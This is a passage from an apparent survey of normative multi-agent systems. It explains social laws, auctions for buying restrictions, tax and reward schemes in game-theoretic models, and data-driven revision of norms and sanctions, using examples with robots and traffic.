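The law with one ban does not prevent a disaster, but it leaves no gap in responsibility. If A obeys, B can save the fish on its own by dumping on day 1, and so can C. If all three factories dump on day 2, B and C are responsible because each had a safe option. If all three dump on day 1, A is responsible because it broke the law. Without a law, no factory can protect the fish alone, so none is responsible. Shi and Naumov favour laws like the one-ban law because they let the factories negotiate a better schedule.

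For laws that prevent disasters outright, finding the fewest bans is equivalent to a well-known problem about hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join more than two points. Each action is a point, and each disaster is an edge joining the actions that cause it together. A law prevents every disaster if it bans at least one point on every edge. Finding the smallest such set of bans is NP-hard, but good approximations exist. A simple method is to go through the disasters in turn and ban every action in each one that the law does not yet prevent. Any adequate law must ban at least one of those actions, so with *n* agents the method uses at most *n* times as many bans as necessary.

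This is a weak guarantee. For the factories, the method bans all nine combinations of factory and day, although three bans are enough. Shi and Naumov avoid laws that leave agents nothing to do by starting from an existing law and only removing bans. They also show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than *n* unless P equals NP, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies many such limits on approximation.

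Shi and Naumov deliberately leave incentives out. Under the law with one ban, B and C can each save the fish by dumping on day 1, but if day 1 is inconvenient, each would prefer that the other do it.

### Asking agents what a law would cost them

Counting bans makes sense only if they all burden agents about equally. A ban on using the fire lane may take away one delivery firm's fastest route and leave another firm unaffected, and usually only the firms know how much they would lose. Wu and colleagues therefore model the designer as buying restrictions from agents in an auction.

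In this model, each agent has a unit cost, the amount it loses for each action the law forbids it. An agent with a unit cost of 10 loses 30 if the law forbids three of its actions. Only the agent knows its unit cost, but everyone knows the probability distribution it is drawn from. The designer lists desirable properties in ATL and assigns each a value. A law is worth the total value of the properties that hold when it is in force.

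Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that write to a shared storage device. If both write at once, the system enters an error state, and avoiding that state is worth 30 to the designer. Ten other properties, such as each agent's ability to gain control of the storage, are each worth 4 to 12. The unit cost is 10 for agent 1 and 15 for agent 2.

| Law | Value | Cost to the agents | Difference |
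|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other controls the storage | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| In addition, an agent in control must write at once | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The strictest law has the highest value, but its two extra bans cost 25 and add only 16 in value. A designer who knew the costs would choose the law with two bans and pay the agents 25. But if the designer pays whatever costs the agents report, each agent has a reason to exaggerate.

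The auction deals with this in three steps:

1. Each agent reports a unit cost *x*.
2. The designer replaces *x* with a higher "virtual" cost, *x* + *F*(*x*)/*f*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability of a cost below *x* and *f*(*x*) is the probability density at *x*. The designer then chooses the law with the greatest value after subtracting the virtual cost of every ban.
3. For each ban, the agent receives the highest unit cost it could have reported without losing that ban.

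An agent's report can change how many of its actions the law restricts, but not the price of each restriction. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, as long as virtual costs never fall as reported costs rise. No honest agent loses by taking part, because each price is at least the agent's unit cost. Wu and colleagues prove that the auction gives the designer the highest expected profit of any mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium and no agent expects to lose.

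### One law and one agent

Suppose a law is worth 10 to the designer and restricts two actions of one agent, and that restricting only one of them achieves nothing. The agent's unit cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Then *F*(*x*) is *x*/10 and *f*(*x*) is 1/10, so the virtual cost is *x* + *x* = 2*x*, twice the reported cost. The designer adopts the law if

10 − 2 × 2*x* ≥ 0

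which holds for reports up to 2.5. The agent could have reported 2.5 for each of the two actions without losing the deal, so it receives 5.

An agent with a unit cost of 1 loses 2 under the law and receives 5, for a gain of 3. If it reports 2 instead, it still receives 5, and if it reports 3, it gets nothing. An agent with a unit cost of 3 would lose 6 under the law. It could get the law adopted by reporting 2, but the payment of 5 would leave it 1 worse off, so it reports 3 and the designer rejects the law. The law would have been worth 10 to the designer and cost the agent 6, so both could have gained from a payment of 8.

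The designer gives up such deals because it cannot pay high-cost agents more without also paying more to low-cost agents, who would report high costs. The table shows the effect of accepting reported costs up to different limits.

| Highest report accepted | Payment | Chance that the designer adopts the law | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 30% | 1.20 |
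| 5 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

The law is worth having whenever the unit cost is below 5, but the most profitable rule rejects it in half of those cases. The rejected cases offer the smallest gains, so the average loss is a quarter of what the designer and the agent could have gained together. A public authority that wanted every worthwhile law would accept reports up to 5, but it would then pay the law's full value every time. Wu and colleagues' auction suits a designer that wants to make a profit, such as the owner of a commercial platform.

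Payments become less regular when part of a law is useful by itself. Suppose that restricting one action is worth 6 and restricting both is worth 10. With the reported cost *x* doubled, the first restriction adds 6 − 2*x* and the second adds 4 − 2*x*. The designer therefore buys both restrictions for reports up to 2, one for reports between 2 and 3, and none above 3. An agent that reports 1 receives 5 in total, 2 for one restriction and 3 for the other, while an agent that reports 2.5 receives 3 for a single restriction.

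### Computing the law and the payments

The payments depend on what the designer would have chosen for every higher report, but Wu and colleagues show that a program needs to consider only a few laws to calculate the payments. Among laws that restrict exactly *n* of an agent's actions, the best one is the same whatever the agent reports, because the report adds the same amount to each law's cost. If the chosen law restricts two of the agent's actions, the program finds the best laws with two, one and no restrictions on that agent. It then calculates the reports at which the designer's choice among these laws changes, which were 2 and 3 in the last example.

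Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best law is FP^NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a program could solve in polynomial time with a perfect solver for NP problems. They translate the problem into an integer linear program, in which a solver maximises a sum subject to linear inequalities. Every variable here is 0 or 1. One group of variables records which actions the law forbids, and another records which formulas hold in which states. The inequalities ensure that every agent has at least one permitted action in every state and that the formulas follow the rules of ATL. For example, the variables for "error" and "not error" must add up to 1.

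Commercial solvers handle large industrial problems of this kind but can take exponential time in the worst case. Wu and colleagues give proofs and small examples, but no running times.

Their inequalities for "eventually" also seem to be incomplete. They let the solver mark "eventually in control" as true in a state if an allowed action leads to a state with the same mark. If the system stays in one state forever and nobody ever gains control, that state can still be marked true because it leads to itself. The solver would choose this mark because true formulas add value. Four of the eleven properties in the storage example are of this kind, with a total value of 36, so the error could change which law the solver selects. Adding variables that count the steps left until the event should fix this.

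### What the payment buys

The model simplifies the agents' interests. It assumes that an agent's cost is the same for every action it gives up. Wu and colleagues justify this by arguing that agents can estimate an average more easily than a separate cost for each action, and they plan to study more general costs. The model also assumes that agents get no benefit from the law itself. The two robots that share a charger would both gain from taking turns, but the auction would count only their costs and pay them to accept the law.

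Wu and colleagues describe their method as self-enforcing because no agent loses by taking part. However, an agent might gain more by taking the money and breaking the law than by obeying it. The model excludes this possibility because adopting a law deletes the forbidden actions.

If violations remain possible, the designer has to make the payment depend on compliance. In the case with one law and one agent, an agent with a unit cost of 1 receives 5 and saves 2 by disobeying. If it forfeits the payment when caught, it obeys as long as the chance of detection is at least 2/5, or 40%. An agent with a unit cost of 2.4 saves 4.80 by disobeying, so it obeys only if the chance is at least 96%. If the operator catches only half of all violations, agents with unit costs above 1.25 would therefore disobey, although the operator buys restrictions in the auction from agents with unit costs up to 2.5.

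## Taxes and rewards as instruments of incentive engineering

A social law takes actions away from agents, even when the designer pays them to accept it. A designer can instead leave every action available and change only what it costs. In *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) asked which outcomes a designer can bring about using taxes alone.

### Goals first, costs second

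In a Boolean game, each agent controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal written as a logical formula. The formula may contain other agents' variables, so an agent can depend on others to reach its goal. Each value of each variable has a cost for the agent that controls it, and the designer can add a tax to any of these costs.

An agent wants first to reach its goal and only then to spend as little as possible. Its utility is

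- 1 + *μ* − *e* if it reaches its goal
- −*e* if it does not

where *e* is the agent's expense, including taxes, and *μ* is the expense of the most expensive choice it could have made. Since *e* is never more than *μ*, an agent that reaches its goal gets at least 1, and an agent that misses it gets at most 0.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a hospital ward at a cost of 1 or around the building at a cost of 3. The designer wants the ward to be quiet, so they tax the route through it. The last column is for a robot whose customer is inside the ward, so it can't reach its goal by driving around the building.

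| Tax on the ward route | Utility of the ward route | Utility of driving around | Utility of driving around if it misses the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 1.50 | −3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 999 | −3 |

Any tax above 2 makes the robot drive around the building if both routes reach the customer. If only the ward route reaches the customer, no tax is high enough to make the robot avoid it, because a higher tax also raises *μ*, and the utility of the ward route never falls below 1.

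Wooldridge and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of someone whose goal is to stay alive and who would pursue it at any level of tax. The assumption is too strong for most delivery firms. If a delivery is worth 20 euros to the firm, a tax above 22 makes it give up the delivery and send the robot around the building. But a programmer can easily make a robot put its goal before any expense, and that robot would pay a tax of 1,000 on every trip.

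### What taxes can achieve

A tax on one agent can help another. In a version of an example by Wooldridge and colleagues, robot 2 can reach its customer by opening a gate, which costs 10, or by taking a lift, which is free. Robot 1 can reach its own customer only if robot 2 opens the gate. Robot 2 takes the lift, so robot 1 fails. If the lift is taxed at 11, robot 2 opens the gate instead and both robots reach their customers. Robot 2 then pays no tax, but it is 10 worse off than it was without the tax.

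Taxes can also produce an equilibrium in a game that has none. Suppose two agents play matching pennies while a side door is shut, but each can reach its goal by itself when the door is open. A third agent controls the door and keeps it shut because opening it costs 1. If the designer taxes keeping the door shut by 10, the third agent opens it, the other two reach their goals, and no agent gains by changing its action.

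Weak implementation requires at least one equilibrium to satisfy the designer's objective. This is possible if and only if some outcome satisfies the objective and no agent that misses its goal in that outcome could reach it by changing only its own choice. The designer can then make the outcome an equilibrium by taxing every choice that departs from it. If all choices initially cost the same, any positive tax is enough. Otherwise, no single tax has to be more than slightly above the highest total cost that an agent can incur.

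Strong implementation also requires every equilibrium to satisfy the objective, and taxes often cannot ensure this. Suppose two robots in a corridor want only to keep to the same side, and the designer wants them to keep right. If both keep left, a robot that switches alone misses its goal, so no tax can eliminate this equilibrium. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) reports that Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge call such equilibria hard, and call an equilibrium soft if taxes or payments between agents can eliminate it. Banning robot 1 from keeping left would work, because robot 2 would then have to keep right to match it.

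Wooldridge and colleagues place both kinds of implementation on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but their argument for strong implementation seems to omit a step. Strong implementation has the same form as Bulling and Dastani's search for a norm set, with a taxation scheme in place of the norm set, and that form puts it on the third level.

When several schemes achieve the objective, the designer can choose the one under which the most agents reach their goals, the one that collects the least tax or the one that taxes agents most equally. Equality can be measured across all agents, or separately among those that reach their goals and those that don't. Wooldridge and colleagues judge each scheme by its worst equilibrium. They point out that fewer agents may reach their goals under the scheme that collects the least tax.

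To set these taxes and rewards, the designer must know every agent's goal, whereas ordinary mechanism design does not require this knowledge. If the designer does not know that the hospital robot has a customer in the ward, the tax of 2.50 raises money but leaves the ward as noisy as before.

### Taxes on systems that keep running

David Hyland, Julian Gutierrez and Michael Wooldridge extend the model to concurrent games in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*. Goals are now formulas of linear temporal logic, such as "always eventually delivered". Every joint action in every state has a cost for each agent. Total costs over an infinite run could be infinite, so agents compare long-run averages. The utility of a run is

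- 1 + *c*\* − *C* if the run satisfies the agent's goal
- −*C* if it does not

where *C* is the agent's average cost per step and *c*\* is the highest cost it could incur in a single step, taxes included. As before, no tax makes an agent prefer a run in which it misses its goal.

Hyland and colleagues call weak implementation E-Nash implementation, because at least one equilibrium must satisfy the designer's objective, and strong implementation A-Nash implementation, because all equilibria must satisfy it. To decide whether E-Nash implementation is possible, the designer can consider taxes that make every action cost the same, so that only the agents' goals matter. Other taxes can remove equilibria from the resulting game but never add any, so E-Nash implementation is possible exactly when this game has an equilibrium that satisfies the objective. Checking this is a known 2EXPTIME-complete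 problem, and deciding whether E-Nash implementation is possible is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

### Taxes that depend on the past

A static taxation scheme assigns a fixed tax to each joint action in each state. A dynamic scheme is a finite-state machine that follows the run and sets new taxes at each step, so the tax on an action can depend on the history. Dynamic schemes are strictly more powerful than static ones for A-Nash implementation, but add no power for E-Nash implementation.

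The reason is that long-run averages are unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. Suppose a robot makes one delivery trip per step at a cost of 2, either along the corridor or through a storeroom. The designer wants it never to enter the storeroom. A static scheme imposes a tax of 50 on each entry. A dynamic scheme imposes a tax of 5 on every trip after the first entry, whichever way the robot goes. The table shows the average cost per trip.

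| Robot enters the storeroom | No tax | Static tax | Dynamic tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Once | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| On every tenth trip | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| On every trip | 2 | 52 | 7 |

A single tax of 50 adds 0.05 to the average after a thousand trips and 0.00005 after a million. In the limit it adds nothing, and neither would a tax of 5,000, so under the static scheme the robot has no reason to avoid a single visit. Under the dynamic scheme, a robot that never enters gets 1 + 7 − 2 = 6, and a robot that enters even once gets 1 + 7 − 7 = 1. The proof by Hyland and colleagues applies the same idea to a game with two agents. Their scheme taxes both agents permanently after the run enters a forbidden state, whichever of them was responsible.

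The dynamic scheme in the table lacks marginal deterrence in Polinsky and Shavell's sense. After its first visit, the robot pays the same whether it returns once or every day. Adding the static tax of 50 solves this, since entering on every trip then costs 57 on average and entering once costs 7.

In this model, only a permanent tax can deter a single violation, because the model measures costs by their long-run average and a tax that ends after a year has no effect on that average. An agent that cares more about next month than about the distant future would respond to an ordinary fine.

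### Which equilibria taxes can remove

A-Nash implementation is possible exactly when E-Nash implementation is possible and taxes can remove all the bad equilibria of the levelled game. To remove an equilibrium, the designer must set taxes so that some agent can lower its cost by switching strategies without losing its goal.

Suppose two robots each always keep left or always keep right, and neither robot's goal depends on these choices. To remove all four combinations, the designer taxes robot 1 whenever the robots are on the same side and robot 2 whenever they are on different sides.

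| Robot 1, robot 2 | Who pays | Result if that robot switches |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | Robot 1 | right, left |
| right, left | Robot 2 | right, right |
| right, right | Robot 1 | left, right |
| left, right | Robot 2 | left, left |

The switches form a cycle, so none of the four combinations is an equilibrium. This works only because there are two robots. To make a single robot switch back and forth between two routes, the designer would have to make each route cheaper than the other, which is impossible.

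Hyland and colleagues prove when taxes can remove a finite number of bad equilibria. Their condition uses arrows, each leading from one outcome to another that a single agent could reach by changing only its own strategy, without losing its goal. Each bad equilibrium needs an arrow leading out of it, and arrows from other outcomes can be added if necessary. Taxes can remove the bad equilibria exactly when the arrows can be drawn so that every cycle involves at least two agents. The designer then sets the taxes so that each arrow leads to a lower cost for the agent that changes its strategy.

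The designer sees what agents do but not their strategies. For example, one robot might always keep to the speed limit, while another keeps to it only until a rival speeds. If nobody speeds, the two robots act identically, so they have to pay the same tax. A cycle therefore counts as closed when it returns to the same run, even if the strategies that produce the run have changed.

This test applies if the designer can assume a fixed limit on the agents' memory. It does not settle the general case, because agents with unlimited memory usually have infinitely many strategies and can have infinitely many bad equilibria. A suitable taxation scheme might then need infinite memory too. Deciding whether A-Nash implementation is possible is 2EXPTIME-hard. In 2023, Hyland and colleagues conjectured that doubly exponential time is not enough to decide it, but left the question open.

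### Rewards from a limited budget

In these models, taxes cost the designer nothing, but the agents' goals limit what taxes can achieve. Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge study the opposite case in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, where the limit is the designer's budget. Their agents have no goals beyond the highest average payoff, so a designer with unlimited money could pay them to follow any run the system allows.

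In their example, two robots carry parcels back and forth between opposite corners of a small grid, on routes that cross. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff, and each arrival in the correct corner adds 3. A trip takes two moves and goes through one of two middle squares, P or Q. The first move yields −1 and the second yields 3 − 1 = 2, so either route averages 0.5 per move. If both robots always use Q, they meet there on every trip, but this is still an equilibrium because the payoffs include no loss from meeting.

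The designer adds 1 to robot A's payoff each time it moves from P into the right corner, and does the same for robot B from Q.

| Robot A's route | Average payoff before | Average payoff after |
|---|---|---|
| Through P both ways | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Through P one way and Q the other | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Through Q both ways | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every equilibrium of the new game, robot A eventually keeps to P and robot B to Q. They may still meet a few times at the start, since a finite number of detours does not affect the average.

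The scheme rewards two moves for each robot, so it uses a budget of 4. The budget counts each reward once, however often the robots collect it, but the designer here pays 1 per step on average, or 1,000 after a thousand steps. The model therefore limits the size of the rewards on offer but not the designer's spending, which is a serious omission for anyone with a fixed sum of money.

Finding equilibria is easier when agents care only about average payoffs. A run can result from an equilibrium if each agent earns at least as much as it could by deviating while all the others try to minimize its payoff. A program can compute these minimum payoffs, then search for a run that meets them and satisfies the designer's formula. Weak and strong implementation are both PSPACE-complete for objectives in linear temporal logic. Both are easier for objectives of the form "if these things happen infinitely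 often, so do those", where weak implementation is NP-complete and strong implementation is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

A designer may also want to find the smallest sufficient budget. For objectives of the simpler form, this problem is FP^NP-complete, as is finding the best law in Wu and colleagues' auction. Gutierrez and colleagues prove this using the travelling salesman problem. In their proof, a robot can retire to a comfortable state at any time, but the designer wants it to keep visiting every city. The smallest budget that keeps it travelling equals the length of the shortest tour.

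Meeting the objective may still leave some agents badly off. Suppose each move costs robot B 2 instead of 1. Without rewards, robot B's average payoff is then −0.5 and robot A's is 0.5. The sum is zero, but if the payoffs represent energy, robot B's battery runs flat. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore let the designer set a minimum either for the sum of the payoffs or for the lowest payoff. The rewards in the table raise robot B's average payoff to 0. To give every robot at least 0.5, the designer has to double robot B's rewards, which raises the budget from 4 to 6.

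Their definition requires even the worst equilibrium to reach the minimum, as a cautious designer would want. The algorithms, however, seem to check only whether some equilibrium reaches it. For objectives in linear temporal logic, checking every equilibrium could also be done in PSPACE.

### Rewards that match a norm

A designer who already has a norm can derive a reward scheme directly from it. *Playing with Norms* (Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) describes a game in which an agent receives 1 if its action is legal and 0 otherwise. An action's legality may depend on what the other agents do, but every agent always has some legal action. The Nash equilibria are exactly the combinations of actions in which everyone acts legally, because an agent acting legally already has the highest possible payoff, while an agent acting illegally can gain by switching to a legal action.

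Their example is a jazz trio in which Keith plays the piano, Gary the double bass and Jack the drums. Each musician must stay idle if either of the others is idle, and must play if both of the others are playing.

| Keith, Gary, Jack | Payoffs | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| piano, bass, drums | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| idle, bass, drums | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| idle, idle, idle | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak intend the norm to guarantee a concert, but the trio can also comply by sitting in silence. The rewards don't close this gap, because they make every legal combination an equilibrium without favouring any of them. If the norm required each musician to play his own instrument, the concert would be the only legal combination.

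Their method also works for large groups if what happens next depends only on how many agents choose each action. A hundred agents with four actions each can combine their actions in about 10⁶⁰ ways, but these combinations give only 176,851 different sets of counts. For a fixed number of actions, a program can find the counts that allow full compliance in time polynomial in the number of agents.

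This game has only the payoffs 1 and 0. An agent that gains by breaking the norm needs a reward larger than that gain, which can be expensive. In the first speeding example, each robot needs more than 2 euros an hour to keep to the limit whatever the other does. The designer would pay more than 4 euros an hour, while the two robots' joint profit would rise by only 4, from 2 to 6. The fine of 3 euros achieved the same result without any payment.

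### Taxes compared with norms

A taxation scheme lists states, actions and amounts, but it doesn't mark any action as a violation. A tax is therefore only a price, and Castelfranchi insists that norms are not prices.

Taxes let a designer steer harmless choices without treating them as wrong, which is sometimes an advantage. Robot 2 did nothing wrong by taking the lift, and a norm against lifts would be hard to justify to its owner. The designer taxed the lift only because robot 1 needed the gate open.

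The disadvantage of a tax is that it creates no violation for other rules and agents to respond to. In the car park, a recorded violation could trigger a duty to pay double or count towards a ban. A dynamic taxation scheme can record the same events, but it can respond only with more taxes. A hospital visitor who would reproach someone for breaking the phone rule also has less reason to reproach someone who has paid for a call. These models also assume that a tax does not change an agent's other motives, but the experiments on crowding out give reason to doubt this for people.

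Taxes also fail where a forbidden action is an agent's only way to reach its goal. Norms that disable actions do not have this limit, since a locked door keeps the robot out of the ward wherever its customer is. Sanctions in Bulling and Dastani's framework can also work in such cases, because an agent's preference list may rank avoiding a fine above everything else. The difference here between a tax and a sanction is an assumption about the agent's preferences, and a fine would not stop a robot whose owner ranks deliveries above all expenses either.

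### Whether learning agents reach the equilibrium

The results on taxes and rewards predict what agents do in equilibrium, but not how they reach it. Many agents learn by trial and error. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) tests whether such agents reach equilibria when they have temporal goals. The tests involved no taxes, and each agent's payoff was the probability of satisfying its goal within an episode of limited length.

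Most common learning methods have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium, because each agent's opponents are changing at the same time. Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q converges under certain conditions. This method calculates an equilibrium for each state and uses the resulting payoffs to evaluate earlier states. The agents must keep trying every action in every state they can reach, and small errors in the estimated payoffs must not cause large jumps in the value of the equilibrium it selects. In tests, Nash-Q finished on only one of eight games, a small repeated game for two players, and ran out of time after 96 hours on the others.

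To test how stable the learned behaviour was, the researchers froze all agents but one, trained that agent further and measured its improvement. They repeated this for every agent and added up the gains. The table shows four of the games, each with the learning method and the agent that did best in it.

| Game | Chance that the agent satisfies its goal | Total gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1.000 | 0.000 |
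| Territory | 0.923 | 0.031 |
| Coins | 0.503 | 0.044 |
| Commons harvest | 0.817 | 0.206 |

The total gain was below 0.05 in seven of the eight games. The exception was a game in which agents collect apples and can zap each other. These figures are encouraging for relying on equilibrium predictions, but they describe the most successful learners, and further training might have led to better deviations.

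A stable outcome can also fall short of what an agent requires. In one pursuit game, a guard needed at least a 30% chance of catching an intruder. Adalat and colleagues calculated that the guard's chance was at most about 18% in any outcome where no agent could gain more than 0.05 by deviating, so more training could not have helped.

Two of the results on taxes look fragile when agents have to learn. In theory, an arbitrarily small tax can be enough to select an outcome, but a learner whose estimates are off by 0.05 may not notice a tax of 0.01. A designer should therefore set taxes well above the theoretical minimum. The permanent tax on the storeroom has a worse problem, because a robot that learns by trial and error will sooner or later enter the storeroom, and from then on it pays 5 on every trip, whichever route it takes. After that, the robot can't learn from the tax to stay out unless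 the system restarts and clears the record.

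## Adjusting norms and sanctions while the system runs

A designer who fixes sanctions in advance has to predict how agents will respond and whether their obedience will help, and either prediction can be wrong. Dell'Anna (2021), in *Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a smart city whose speed limits may no longer keep traffic safe and moving after the weather changes or more driverless cars arrive. The city may also change its aims, such as by giving more weight to emissions. Even if its aims stay the same, it has to guess how a speed limit will affect traffic jams, because each driver controls only their own speed, not whether a jam forms.

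The alternative is to start with a provisional sanction, observe what happens and adjust the sanction. In a simple version based on the deterrence condition, the designer raises the fine until violations stop, which is appropriate only if obeying the norm does some good.

### Disobeyed norms and useless norms

Dell'Anna classifies systems by whether agents mostly obey the norms and whether the system meets its objective.

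| | Objective met | Objective missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents mostly obey** | No change needed | Obedience isn't enough, or does harm |
| **Agents mostly disobey** | The norm may be unnecessary | More obedience may help |

A higher fine can help only in the bottom right cell. If a 10 km/h limit causes queues on a busy road, perfect obedience makes them worse.

A program can distinguish these cases by comparing how often the system meets its objective when agents obey the norm and when they violate it. The program should try to reduce violations if obedience gives better results, and lower the sanction if it gives worse ones. Sometimes the system still misses its objective even though agents obey every norm and obeying each one works better than violating it. Dell'Anna concludes that the designers have probably overlooked something in that case.

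### Choosing the next sanction

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, describe a program that revises the sanction for a single norm in a loop:

1. It records the traffic conditions, whether drivers obeyed the norm and whether the system met its objectives.
2. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. The network estimates the chance of meeting the objectives with and without obedience, separately for each context, such as dense traffic with an obstacle.
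3. If this chance is too low, it chooses a new sanction.
4. It enforces the new sanction and starts observing again.

The program receives an estimate of drivers' preferences, rather than learning them from the records, and uses it to calculate the largest share of drivers who might speed at each sanction. The simulation has four types of driver. Three like to drive fast and will accept a sanction of up to 2, up to 1, or 0 to do so, and the fourth is cautious. If the types are equally common, 75% of drivers have a reason to speed when the sanction is 0, 50% when it is 1, 25% when it is 2, and none when it is 3.

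Suppose the sanction is 1 and half the drivers speed. The system meets its objectives in 95% of the observations where drivers obey and 45% of those where they speed, so it succeeds 70% of the time, below the 90% target.

The simpler of two strategies, called "synergy", uses only the direction of the change. Obedience raises the success rate, so the program moves to the nearest untried sanction that should reduce speeding, which is 2. If a quarter of drivers still speed, the system succeeds 82.5% of the time and the program has to try another sanction. The other strategy, "sensitivity", also calculates the size of the change. Each cut of 10 percentage points in speeding adds 5 points to the success rate, so speeding has to fall by 40 points, to 10%. A sanction of 3 comes closer to that level than 2 does, so the program goes straight to 3.

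Both strategies treat correlation as causation. Cars stuck in a jam cannot speed, so obedience and halted cars may occur together in the records. The program could then treat obedience as a cause of jams and lower the sanction. Separate estimates for light and dense traffic reduce this problem but don't remove it, because dense traffic sometimes flows and sometimes stops. The loop can correct the mistake only after trying the lower sanction.

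### The ring-road simulations

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the strategies on a simulated two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without a halted car blocking the outer lane. Laps had to take less than 2.5 times as long as on an empty road, with fewer than 10% of cars at a standstill. The speed limit was 3 or 8 metres per second, and the fast drivers preferred 15. With four possible sanctions in each of four contexts, there were 4⁴ = 256 configurations.

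Over six scenarios, the sensitivity strategy needed 4.98 steps on average to find a configuration that met the target, and the synergy strategy needed 14.73. The best of three search methods that did not use the records needed 31.48.

However, those three methods were weak baselines, because they searched near the current configuration and their step counts included backtracking. A program could instead try untested configurations in random order. If *k* of the 256 configurations work, finding one this way takes (256 − *k*)/(*k* + 1) revisions on average. The table compares the methods in the five scenarios for which the paper states *k*.

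| Drivers and speed limit | *k* | Synergy | Sensitivity | Best method without records | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, 3 m/s | 73 | 15.8 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Equal mix, 8 m/s | 17 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 49.4 | 13.3 |
| Mostly cautious, 3 m/s | 10 | 50.0 | 14.1 | 28.9 | 22.4 |
| Mostly cautious, 8 m/s | 49 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 59.4 | 4.1 |
| Mostly fast and rich, 8 m/s | 65 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 2.9 |

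Sensitivity beats random order in four of the five scenarios, but synergy does so in only two. However, synergy changes the sanction as little as possible, whereas random order would change it erratically.

In the third scenario, one norm works only if some drivers break it. Between 9% and 17% of drivers still sped in light traffic with an obstacle under all ten successful configurations, so a fine high enough to stop all speeding would have missed the target.

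*Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020), by the same researchers, extended the method to several norms. Dell'Anna reports twelve experiments with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. In the hardest, only 3 of 256 configurations worked. A strategy that calculated the changes for both norms together found one after an average of 12 revisions. Another strategy, which calculated the change for each norm as if the other would stay the same and then changed both, took an average of 52.

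Dell'Anna estimates that a random strategy would explore 98.8% of the configurations in this experiment. That seems to be a mistake, since trying them in random order would take about 63 revisions and explore about 25%. The best strategy is therefore about five times as fast as random search, while the worst is only slightly faster.

### Learning a better norm from records

If obeying a norm does no good, the designer has to change the norm itself. An earlier version of the program, described in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, switched between norms prepared in advance. A designer without prepared norms can try to derive one from records of past behaviour.

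Suppose each record, or trace, describes one car's journey along a motorway, and someone has labelled each journey good or bad. The program looks for a conditional prohibition that every bad journey violates and no good journey violates. For example, cars that enter the second kilometre might have to stay below 70 km/h until they reach the seventh. The labels can depend on something that isn't part of the norm, such as emissions.

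Sometimes no such norm exists. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that fits the car park. A good car spends one step in a bay, then drives to the exit and leaves, while a bad car spends two steps in the bay before doing the same. A conditional prohibition cannot separate them unless the states record how many steps a car has spent in the bay.

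Even deciding whether a suitable norm exists is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a set of journeys. Some of the journeys force the norm to have a particular trigger and a particular forbidden state. A journey from the trigger to the forbidden state is then legal only if a deadline comes in between. Each variable *x* gets two further states, "*x* true" and "*x* false", and two journeys ensure that exactly one of them is a deadline:

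- In a good journey, the car passes through both states between the trigger and the forbidden state, so at least one must be a deadline.
- In a bad journey, the car goes from the trigger to the forbidden state twice, once through each state, so at least one must not be a deadline.

The condition "*x* or *y* or not *z*" becomes a good journey through "*x* true", "*y* true" and "*z* false", so at least one of these must be a deadline. A norm that classifies all the journeys correctly therefore gives variable values that make the formula true. This means a quick method for finding norms would also solve such formulas quickly.

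A designer may prefer to change an existing norm as little as possible, for example because people already accept it. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding such a minimal revision is NP-complete too.

In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) therefore use an approximate method that runs in polynomial time. It generates stricter and looser variants of the current norm and keeps the one that classifies the most journeys correctly. They tested it in 100 simulations of a ten-kilometre motorway, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed norm. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norm. A journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second.

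| Journeys used to measure accuracy | Original norms | Revised norms |
|---|---|---|
| Those used for the revision | 54% | 78% |
| A quarter held back from the same simulations | 53% | 78% |
| New journeys with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

A norm that forbids nothing would classify about 53% of the journeys correctly, because that share of them were good, and the original norms did hardly better. The revised norms did much better on journeys from the same simulations, but most of the improvement disappeared when the drivers faced no norm. This is a problem because every revision changes the conditions under which agents act, so the next journeys may differ from the recorded ones. The tests also don't measure whether emissions fall once the new norm is in force.

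### Creating norms after conflicts

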